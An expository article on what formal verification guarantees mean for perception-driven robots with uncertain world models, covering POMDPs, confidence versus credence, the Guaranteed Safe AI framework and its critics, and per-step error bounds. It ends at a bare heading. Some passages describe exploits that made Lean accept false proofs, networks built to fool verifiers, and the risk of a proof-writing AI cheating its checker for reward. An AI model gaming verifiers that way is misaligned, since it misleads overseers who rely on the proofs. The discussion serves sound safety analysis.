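# What a verification guarantee means when the agent's world model is uncertain

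## The agent, its estimate of the world and the model used in the proof

A verification guarantee is a proof, or a computed bound, showing that a system stays safe relative to a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. Engineers use verification most often on hardware designs, where the model can closely match the finished chip. Self-driving cars, drones and delivery robots are harder to verify because nobody can fully describe their surroundings. These machines perceive their surroundings through cameras and neural networks, so the component that chooses their actions works from an estimate. The model in the proof is also an estimate, since engineers fit much of it to data. A proof about such a machine can therefore be correct and still describe a world slightly different from the one the machine operates in.

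In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) reviewed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (machines in which software steers a physical process) and extracted 321 guarantees and the 423 assumptions behind them. The papers often left their assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified.

### Once round the loop

An agent is anything that acts on observations of its surroundings, such as a delivery robot standing at a kerb. The *state* is the set of facts about the agent and its surroundings that determine what can happen next. For the robot, these are its position, its speed and whether a vehicle is coming. A sensor such as a camera turns the state into an *observation*, here an image. Learned perception, usually a neural network, turns the image into a *state estimate*, which for this robot may be as crude as "clear" or "vehicle". The *policy* is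 the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Here it takes the estimate and returns "wait" or "cross". The action and the old state together produce the next state, and the loop starts again.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the same loop as four equations:

$$o_t = g(s_t, e_t), \qquad \hat{s}_t = h(o_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(\hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$$

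At time step $t$ the true state is $s_t$, and $e_t$ is a random draw from the environment that represents anything that changes the image but isn't part of the state, such as glare, rain or dirt on the lens. The sensor $g$ produces the observation $o_t$, the perception network $h$ produces the state estimate $\hat{s}_t$, the policy $\pi$ produces the action $u_t$, and the dynamics $f$ produce the next state. The true state appears in the first and last equations, but the policy never receives it. *Perception error* is the difference between $\hat{s}_t$ and $s_t$. It causes harm through the action, because the robot chooses an action that suits the estimated road rather than the actual one.

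The systems researchers study vary this pattern. In one of Peper and colleagues' test cases, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from a picture, but the policy receives the true velocity, so only the position is an estimate. The braking system in Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues' *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) has an object detector that outputs a single bit, obstacle or no obstacle, and a controller that reacts only to the latest bit. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, study controllers in which one network maps images directly to actions, so there is no separate state estimate to inspect. They also point out that most verification research has dealt with the easy special case in which the controller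 receives the exact state from the sensor.

### The world model

A *world model* is a mathematical description of how states change and how they produce observations. In the equations above, it covers $f$, $g$ and the distribution of $e_t$.

Roboticists use the term more loosely. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that recent papers have applied it to video predictors and even to predictive structures inside large policies. The survey defines a world model more narrowly, as one that predicts what comes next from the current state or observation and an action. A planner needs to know how the future changes with the action, so plausible video is not enough. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) lists symbolic equations, neural networks and video generators among the forms a world model can take.

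Verification also requires a model that a proof tool can reason about. No formula gives the image a camera will produce, so Akinwande and colleagues train a small network to generate the image for a given state, with a few adjustable inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. They build the network only from operations whose outputs existing tools can bound. The proof uses these generated images, and they state that the guarantee carries over to the real system to the extent that the model is faithful.

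A world model doesn't have to contain everything. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for building AI systems around quantitative guarantees, says that the right level of detail depends on the safety requirement and the context of use. The model should include every future effect that bears on the requirement. For a robot at a kerb, the model can omit the colour of an approaching van, but not its speed if the robot might still be in the road when the van arrives.

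### Safety properties and verification

A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. The lecture notes *What is verification?* express this in terms of states, as the system never entering the unsafe region. Cleaveland and colleagues use a test that is easier to apply in doubtful cases, which is whether a finite stretch of behaviour can violate the property. Once the robot has rolled out in front of a van, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "The robot eventually reaches the far side" is not a safety property, because no finite wait violates it and the robot could still cross later.

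Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language that adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A simple formula for the robot is: *always, if a vehicle is coming, the robot is not in the road.* A robot that never moves satisfies this formula, so researchers often prove a "reach-avoid" property, which requires the agent to reach its goal and stay out of the unsafe region on the way. Akinwande and colleagues count a system as safe only if it does both.

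*Verification* means establishing that a policy satisfies the property in the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". In Akinwande and colleagues' study of emergency braking, the procedure divides the possible starting states into cells. It first simulates many runs from each cell and marks the whole cell unsafe if any run is confirmed unsafe. For the remaining cells, it computes regions guaranteed to contain every state the car could reach. A cell counts as verified if those regions avoid the unsafe states and end in the goal. With colour images, the procedure classified more than 80% of the state space as either verified or unsafe. The rest stayed unresolved because it neither proved those cells safe nor found a crash in them.

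When chance affects the outcome, a yes-or-no guarantee is usually unrealistic, so engineers ask for a probability instead. Probabilistic model checking programs, such as PRISM and Storm, compute the probability that the property holds in the model. If the model leaves some choices open, these programs can check every way of making them and return the lowest probability of safety.

### Models in which the agent sees the state, and models in which it does not

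The standard model for such calculations is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, where $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The next state depends only on the present state and action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses the example of a corridor of four squares, one of which is the goal. The agent can try to move east or west. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, or stays put if a wall blocks it.

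An MDP can include any amount of uncertainty about what an action will do, but it assumes the agent always knows its current state. Kaelbling and colleagues state that the agent in an MDP has "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". The agent in their corridor example lacks these abilities, because the three squares other than the goal look identical to it.

A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, drops the assumption. It keeps the states, actions and transitions and adds a set of observations, with the probability of each observation in each state. These observation probabilities account for a detector's misses and false alarms. Since the agent can't act on the state itself, it acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it may be in, given what it has observed. Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator and a policy, much as in the loop above,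 but their estimator passes on the whole belief, while a typical perception network passes on only its best guess. They rejected using a single best guess as insufficient in general. An agent that is lost may do best to look for a landmark, but it can't tell that it is lost from a single guess about its position.

An engineer who only wants to check a fixed policy can avoid using beliefs. The robot cannot see the true state, but the engineer's model can include it, along with the detector's reports and whatever the robot remembers of earlier ones. The combined model is again an ordinary MDP. Cleaveland and colleagues take this approach, joining a model of the detector to a model of the car and its controller. Beliefs become hard to avoid when the task is to *find* a good policy, because what the agent should do then depends on the quality of its information.

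### Uncertainty about the state, the numbers and the structure

The robot at the kerb may be unsure whether a vehicle is coming. A POMDP represents this uncertainty about the current state, and the robot may reduce it by looking again.

The engineer may be unsure whether the detector misses 10% of vehicles or 15%. The robot's belief does not reflect this uncertainty about the model, because the robot uses the miss rate to compute its belief. Testing the detector on a few thousand labelled images will reduce the uncertainty much more than taking more looks at this road this afternoon. A common way to account for such uncertainty is an interval MDP, which gives each transition probability as a range.

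The model may also have the wrong structure. It may contain no cyclists, allow vehicles only from the left, or treat two events as unrelated when they share a cause. In *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) distinguish models that differ only in their probabilities from models that differ in which transitions are possible. Intervals deal with differences in probabilities but do much less for differences in possible transitions. In Cleaveland and colleagues' definition, a transition has either a probability of exactly zero or a range wholly above zero, so widening the other ranges never adds a transition that the engineer left out. Badings and colleagues describe a partial answer, the multiple-environment MDP, which is a finite list of candidate models with different transitions and helps if the true structure is on the list.

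Other people's behaviour can fall under several of these headings. A driver who brakes on seeing the robot is part of the state, how often drivers brake is a number in the model, and whether the model lets them react at all is part of its structure. An interview about a textbook on decision-making, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), names other people's behaviour as a separate source of uncertainty.

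### Chance and ignorance, confidence and credence

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between *aleatory* uncertainty (many papers write "aleatoric"), which comes from chance variation in the world, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Badings and colleagues illustrate both with a car. Applying the same force to the accelerator repeatedly produces slightly different speeds, for reasons too complex to track, and this uncertainty is aleatory. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic, and weighing the car would remove it. Both kinds can occur together, as when the detector's miss on a given look is due to chance and its miss rate is unknown.

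The line between chance and ignorance depends on the model. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, observes that supposedly irreducible uncertainty shrinks when someone measures an additional feature. Suppose the detector's misses look random until a light meter shows that most of them happen at dusk. Part of what was chance is now predictable. But *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) points out that an additional feature also spreads the same data over more situations, which increases ignorance even as it reduces chance. The engineer now has to estimate a miss rate for dusk from only the images taken at dusk.

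*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in several incompatible senses. One confusion it lists is between a model's subjective uncertainty and its measured performance, such as how often it classifies correctly. A similar confusion affects statements about guarantees, and two more terms help to avoid it.

*Confidence* is how often a statistical procedure yields a true bound over repeated samples of data. *Credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and it depends on a prior, the belief held before seeing the data. Suppose a tester shows a new detector 20 vehicles and it misses none. A detector with a true miss rate of 14% would miss none about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$), so the tester can report with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 14%. This means that the procedure,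 repeated on fresh samples, gives a true bound at least 95% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that this detector's miss rate is at most 14%.

The tester needs a prior to calculate a probability of that kind. Suppose the miss rate must be either 1% or 10%, and the tester initially considers the two equally likely. After the clean run, Bayes' rule gives the 10% rate a probability of about 13%. For a colleague who was initially 90% sure of the 10% rate, that probability is about 57%. Both saw the same 20 vehicles and neither made a mistake, and the confidence bound is 14% for both.

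Peper and colleagues use confidence for the claim that a model fitted to training data contains the true system, and a Bayesian credence for the claim that the model still fits a new environment. In their summary they call this credence "confidence" too, which is common usage but easy to misread. The beliefs in a POMDP are also credences, and Kaelbling and colleagues call them the agent's subjective probability.

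### A robot at a road crossing

Suppose the robot reaches a road crossing, and a vehicle is coming with probability 0.1. When there is a vehicle, the detector misses it in 10% of looks and returns "clear". When the road is empty, the detector raises a false alarm in 5% of looks. The robot looks twice and crosses only if both looks are clear. Otherwise it stays at the kerb.

The only part of the state that matters is whether a vehicle is coming, and in the simplest model this does not change between the two looks. The 0.1 describes the traffic, while the 10% and the 5% describe how states produce observations. The policy is the two-look rule, and the safety property is that the robot never enters the road while a vehicle is coming. Only a miss can lead the robot to violate this property, since a false alarm just delays it.

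These figures give the detector's error rate for one look, but the rule uses two, and a 10% miss rate per look doesn't determine how often both looks will miss. If misses come from random noise in the image, the second look is a fresh chance to catch the vehicle. If they come from a parked lorry that hides the oncoming lane, a second look from the same spot will probably miss the vehicle too.

Before the robot sets out, an engineer asking how safe this rule is might want to know in what share of its arrivals at the kerb the rule will send it into the path of a vehicle. At the kerb, after two clear looks, someone might instead ask how likely it is that a vehicle is coming anyway.

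## What a guarantee says about the world and what it assumes

A proof about the robot at the kerb applies to a model. To conclude that the robot is safe on an actual street, an engineer needs further premises that the proof can't establish.

Call one complete history of the robot and its surroundings a *behaviour*. Let $R$ be the set of behaviours the real system can produce, $M$ the set the model can produce, $S$ the set that satisfies the safety property, and $H$ the set in which nobody comes to harm. The argument from the proof to the street is then a chain:

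$$R \subseteq M \subseteq S \subseteq H$$

The proof establishes the middle link, $M \subseteq S$, provided its checker works correctly. The link $R \subseteq M$ holds if the model includes everything that can really happen, and $S \subseteq H$ holds if the property rules out the harm people care about. When the guarantee is a probability, the links become inequalities, so harm must be no more likely than a violation of the property, and a violation must be no more likely in reality than the verifier computed for the model.

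### The property captures the harm

*The Singapore Consensus* sums up verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?", so a system can pass verification and still fail validation.

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression library, along with proofs in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked mathematics. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that another AI agent ran the library more than 105 million times on files designed to break it and found no memory errors in the verified code. But the agent crashed the library with a 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes, because the program tried to reserve that much memory. Nobody had proved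 anything about the code that reads archive headers. The compression theorem is also weak on its own, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it.

The robot's property forbids it to be in the road while a vehicle is coming, but still allows it to roll up to the edge of the kerb and startle a cyclist into swerving. An engineer who thinks of this can add a clause, but a planner that searches hard for quick crossings will tend to find gaps nobody thought of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* connects this problem to Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks harm in ordinary situations may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. One remedy is a property stricter than safety requires, such as keeping the robot a metre back from the kerb until it crosses, though this also rules out some harmless behaviour.

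### The model contains the real system's behaviour

A *sound abstraction* is a simplified model, or set of models, that contains every behaviour of the real system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines this formally by linking each real state to the abstract states that represent it. Whenever the real system can step from one state to another, the model must be able to step from the abstract states for the first to the abstract states for the second.

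Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model in which a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be accurate even if nobody knows the temperature. Suppose the robot needs six seconds to cross and no vehicle exceeds 50 km/h. A vehicle covers at most 83 m in that time, so 83 m of empty road is enough, and the engineer needn't know the speed of any particular van. But the limit has to be true, and the proof doesn't apply to a van at 60 km/h, which covers 100 m. Assuming a limit of 100 km/h would include that van, but the robot would then need 167 m of empty road. On a street with a bend 120 m away, it could never see that far, so it would never cross. It is easy to make a model sound by assuming very little, but hard to do so while still letting the robot do its job.

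A Mars landing shows how much a verified model can leave out. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) recalls that engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover. They obtained a guarantee that flaws in the code would not make the software fail. The guarantee did not cover the descent itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk of failure to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

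Even within a computer, the running program can differ from the one in the proof. Verifiers for neural networks typically bound the output a network would have in exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, and the rounding depends on the precision and order of the operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect and exploit these features of the machine. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because they designed the networks to deceive, the result proves that the gap exists but not how often it matters for ordinary networks. The lean-zip experiment found a similar gap by accident. Lean's runtime, the supporting code under every compiled Lean program, miscalculated the size of a huge array, reserved about 23 bytes and let the program write past the end of that memory.

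Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes, and no improvement in the model will fix this. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a particular system, and accepts that people would then also have to trust that the hardware has no hidden changes.

### The verifier is correct

Lean's *kernel* is the part of the program that checks each proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, and the kernel accepted it. Kumar had exploited a bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. According to Lean's release notes (2026), nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar had also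 exploited a different one there. A second checker is therefore good protection against an honest mistake, but less so against someone who can study both checkers. Lean had fixed another kernel bug six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an AI model.

In September the security company Trail of Bits produced a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). For one odd request to cut a piece out of a string, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string and its compiled code gave the whole string. Combining the two answers yields a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The proof used a feature that requires the reader to trust Lean's compiler too, and the kernel was not at fault. Lean lists this extra assumption when a user asks which axioms a proof uses.

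People built all of these false proofs on purpose, and an engineer checking honest work is unlikely to encounter one. The risk is greater when an AI system writes the proofs and its trainers reward it for each one the checker accepts. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, discussed such training in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the British research funder ARIA. He expects a trusted kernel to be much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is a good reason to prefer proofs to tests, but the bugs of 2026 show that deliberate cheating can still sometimes work.

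### The property is about the true state

Now suppose the robot has a range sensor and must stay at least 5 m from any moving vehicle. Let $d$ be the true distance and $\hat{d}$ the perception system's estimate. An engineer proves that $\hat{d}$ never falls below 5 m. The verifier is correct and the model of the robot's movements is sound, but perception can overestimate the distance by half a metre. When $\hat{d}$ is 5 m, $d$ may be 4.5 m, which violates the requirement even though the statement the engineer proved is still true.

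A bound on the perception error restores the claim. If $|\hat{d} - d| \le e$ in every situation the robot can reach, and the engineer proves that $\hat{d} \ge 5 + e$, then

$$d \;\ge\; \hat{d} - e \;\ge\; (5 + e) - e \;=\; 5.$$

If the error is at most 0.5 m, the engineer has to prove that the estimate stays above 5.5 m, so the robot keeps half a metre further away than it would with perfect perception. Underestimates do no harm here, so the engineer only needs to bound overestimates. But the guarantee now also depends on the bound $e$ being correct, and a trustworthy $e$ is hard to obtain for a learned network.

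A margin of this kind also needs a numerical estimate. The detector in the road-crossing example returns only "clear" or "vehicle", so there is nothing to add $e$ to. The two-look rule is certain to satisfy the property "the robot never crosses after a look that returned 'vehicle'", but this guarantee doesn't protect against a vehicle that the detector misses twice. To cover that case, the engineer has to include the detector's misses in the model and accept a probabilistic guarantee.

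### Four strengths of guarantee

Some guarantees hold *for every possible behaviour* in the model. "The robot never crosses after fewer than two clear looks" can be one of these, but "The robot never enters the road while a vehicle is coming" can't, because in the model the detector can miss a vehicle twice.

A guarantee can instead hold *with a stated probability*. If a vehicle is coming on 10% of arrivals, the detector misses 10% of vehicles on each of its two looks, and those misses are independent, the robot crosses in front of a vehicle on one in 1,000 arrivals ($0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$). The engineer has treated all of these numbers as known.

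Usually someone has estimated them, and then the guarantee holds only *with confidence in the data*. For example, the new detector missed none of 20 vehicles, which supports a miss rate of at most 14% with 95% confidence. Under the same assumptions about traffic and independence, the robot crosses in front of a vehicle on at most $0.1 \times 0.14^2$ of arrivals, about two in 1,000. The 95% and the two in 1,000 are separate figures, and multiplying them would not give the probability of an accident.

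Finally, a guarantee can hold *by credence over models*. The tester has a credence of about 13% in a 10% miss rate and the rest in a 1% rate, so averaging over both models gives about 1.4 dangerous crossings in 10,000 arrivals. The colleague who started out 90% sure of the higher rate gets about 5.8 in 10,000 from the same test. Someone told only that the risk is "below one in 1,000" cannot tell whether that figure comes from a long record of tests or from an optimistic prior.

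Stronger forms of guarantee are not always more useful. For judging the risk of accidents, a well-supported probability that the robot will hit something is more informative than a universal guarantee about how many times it looks.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* turns these premises into a design for AI systems in general. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee may use one world model or specification, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them. The specification must encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must establish that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover every relevant future effect and, where feasible,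 err on the side of including too much.

The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The definition also allows a considerably weaker guarantee, an estimate that would converge on a correct bound given unlimited computation. Ammann acknowledges that nobody can rely on this estimate at any given moment, because the computation may not yet have found a way the system could fail.

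The paper ranks world models on six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples here apply these levels to the robot.

| Level | World model | Example at the road crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the implementation | A policy trained on recordings of past crossings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that generates street video |
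| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models people have made | A system that proposes traffic models and gives weight to those traffic engineers use |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A model of traffic and detector errors that engineers have checked in full |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A braking model with a proof that it covers everything physics allows |
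| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | "Never cross after fewer than two clear looks" |

Level 5 is at the top because no error in a world model can undermine it. But the paper notes that, without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what happens afterwards. The level that assumes least about the world therefore can't cover most of the harms people worry about. One system can mix levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of its own machinery and a weaker one of the people around it.

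The paper requires the world model to carry two kinds of uncertainty. *Bayesian* uncertainty comes with probabilities, like the tester's 13% for the higher miss rate. With *Knightian* uncertainty, the model gives a set of possibilities without probabilities, and the guarantee has to hold for each one. The paper suggests treating human behaviour this way, because it may be impossible to build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. For example, the robot's engineer might not know how often drivers brake for robots, and could require the proof to hold whether or not the driver brakes.

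If the engineer used only probabilities, they would have to invent a figure for the drivers, and the final number would depend on it. If they used only sets, the model would have to allow the detector to miss every vehicle, since each miss is possible, and the robot would be safe only if it stayed at the kerb.

### Missing rules and missing data

Dickson argues that the framework requires models nobody can build. Proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and physics, chemistry and biology don't have such rules. Even if they did, a proof about the real world would need detailed data about the starting conditions. Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate a whole body for years to predict precisely what a new virus does to a person. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In 2024 Google researchers finished mapping about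 a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that present physics is completely accurate for many practical purposes, since effects such as quantum gravity don't matter to today's AI systems. But it acknowledges that deriving usable models from physics would take immense computation. It also acknowledges that even someone with perfect knowledge of physics couldn't tell from that alone whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to measure.

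On the question of data, Ammann replies that Dickson demands precision where a sound bound would be enough. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and to show that no pairing lets the virus in. Nobody would have to predict how often a patient will cough. The check would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a conservative test.

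This reply refutes the claim that guarantees need complete data, but it doesn't show that the smaller model can be built, since someone still has to produce a sound model of how those proteins interact. The property in the example is also too narrow. Dickson mentions that a dangerous sequence could cause harm if someone used gene-editing tools to insert it directly into a cell's DNA, and a check on how viruses enter cells would not detect that.

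Dickson also objects that advocates promise a 0% failure rate for machines in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñe replied that the paper doesn't depend on a zero failure rate, because the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. The definition supports him. Dickson says he would find claims about rough estimates much more reasonable, so the dispute is partly about the word "guarantee". The rest is about whether anyone can justify the bound on the probability of harm.

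### Whether the problem has only moved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, says of the framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent the time listing the threats and examining them directly. He also thinks networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools.

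*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates a version of this objection. It answers that a world model can include its own uncertainty, for example as a small chance of error at each step, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. It also argues that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate world models are possible. This second argument is weak because a planner needs to predict well only along the path it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen, in a form that people can audit.

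Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. A developer who relies on tests, for example, assumes that the world will resemble the tests. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, but more people may be able to inspect it once the beliefs are written down. The reply doesn't settle the practical question of whether that justifies the effort of building the model.

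Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, agrees in a comment under Ammann's post that verifying today's large networks directly is probably impractical. He would instead put a *gatekeeper* between the network and the world. The network can run any computation, but it must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper allows only actions whose proofs are valid. On the complexity of the world, Omohundro points out that engineers design systems to be predictable and don't have to verify whatever they happen to find. For machines that synthesise DNA, he and Max Tegmark had in mind a list of permitted sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, and a proof that the machine makes nothing else.

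The list makes the proof far easier, but it leaves the board to judge, without a proof, what is biologically harmless. As Hatfield-Dodds says, this transfers the problem, though the transfer is useful if the board judges well and the machine would otherwise make anything a customer orders.

Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded. In the same discussion he called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He likes Ammann's proposal to monitor systems while they run, but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the robot's guarantee depends on the 50 km/h limit, and measuring the speed of passing vehicles is a sensible way to find out whether the guarantee still applies. However, the warning may come too late if the first speeding van arrives when the robot is halfway across.

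### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, the largest practical test of these ideas that their proponents describe. Dalrymple started the programme, and Ammann has since become its director. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

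Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons for changing the programme's direction. The first is that AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building general tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple had explained in the interview that ordinary AI development would probably supply many of the abilities those models were meant to have. The second is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. There it can build on an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

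The new starting point is close to where Dickson thought formal methods already worked, though the thesis doesn't present this as a concession. Its later targets still include power grids, medical devices and other physical systems, and it still requires both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann writes in the thesis, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will have reason to shift their attention from the proofs to their assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation has published a list of the assumptions behind its Lean proofs about SP1, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Readers have to trust the tools that translate the code and its specification into Lean, any processing of the code after that translation, and the theorem statements, with every axiom and hypothesis they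 rely on.

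## How small model errors add up over a run

No model of a street can be exact, so an engineer may have to accept one that is slightly wrong at every step. How much of the guarantee remains depends on the size of that error and the length of the run.

### The decay bound

The usual measure of the error is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that in the model an approaching driver brakes with probability 0.6, keeps the same speed with probability 0.3 and speeds up with probability 0.1, while the true figures are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two distributions overlap in 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9 of their probability, and the distance is the remaining 0.1. In general,

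$$d(P,Q) \;=\; \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)| \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)| \;=\; 1-\sum_x \min\big(P(x),Q(x)\big).$$

Now suppose this distance is at most $e$ at every step and after every history, where the outcome of a step includes what the detector reports. An argument called *coupling* limits the damage. Imagine running the model and the real street side by side, with the same policy and the same starting point. At each step, draw one shared outcome for both with a probability equal to the overlap, and otherwise draw separate outcomes from what is left of each distribution. Each run on its own still follows the right probabilities. But as long as the two histories match, they match for one more step with probability at least $1-e$, so they match for all $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^n$. If the histories match, the safety property holds in both runs or in neither. Only runs that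 have separated can make the two probabilities differ, so

$$\big|P_{\text{real}}(\text{safe}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{safe})\big| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^n \;\le\; ne.$$

With $e = 0.001$, the possible loss is about 9.5 percentage points after 100 steps and 63 after 1,000. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. The loss matters most when the computed risk is small. If a verifier computes a collision risk of 0.1% over 100 steps, the real risk could be as high as 9.6% under the bound. Keeping the added risk to 0.1 percentage points would require a model error of about one in 100,000 per step.

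A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the same rule. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy proved safe in the model should be safe in reality over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This requires the chance of an error at each step to be at most $\epsilon$ given that the model has been right so far. If $\epsilon$ limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to $1-n\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that probability is zero after 1,000 steps, compared with 37% under the footnote's rule.

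No one can improve the bound without further assumptions. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a two-state example that translates directly to safety. In the model, a safe robot stays safe forever, but the real robot has a chance $e$ of crashing at each step and never recovers from a crash. So the real probability that it is still safe after $n$ steps is exactly $(1-e)^n$.

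### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from rewards, has a similar result called the *simulation lemma*. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to work out how often an agent must try each action in a state before it can rely on its model there. The lemma states that if every transition probability and reward in the model is close enough to the true one, any policy earns nearly the same return in the model as in the true environment. The allowed error shrinks with the squares of the number of states, the length of the run and the largest possible return.

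Later versions use a discount factor $\gamma$, which weights a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$ and gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right, the standard bound on the error in a policy's return is $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$. Lobel and Parr showed that this overcounts. The standard proof lets the model misplace a fresh share $e$ of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They tracked the overlap instead, as in the coupling argument, and obtained

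$$\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma e)}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.05$, the old bound allows an error of 495 in a return that can't exceed 100. The new bound allows an error of 83, which is within the possible range but still of little use to an engineer.

### Average error and worst-case error

Engineers usually measure a model's error as an average over test data, but the decay bound depends on the worst-case error. An average of 0.001 could mean an error of 0.001 everywhere, or a model that is completely wrong in one situation out of 1,000, such as low sun on a wet road, and perfect in the rest. In the second case, the average does not limit the error for a robot that meets those conditions on every evening round.

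*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out both kinds of simulation lemma. One uses the largest model error over all states and actions, and the other uses the average error over data collected by an earlier policy. The second matches what is measured in training, but it is a poor guide to the model's error under a new policy that visits different states.

Kearns and Singh dealt with this by trusting the model only in "known" states, which the agent had visited often enough. Their reduced model sends every transition out of the known states to a single state with no reward and no exit. A safety engineer can do the same by counting every departure from well-tested conditions as a crash. The guarantee then covers those departures, though the robot may have to refuse many crossings that would have been safe.

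### Policies that exploit the model

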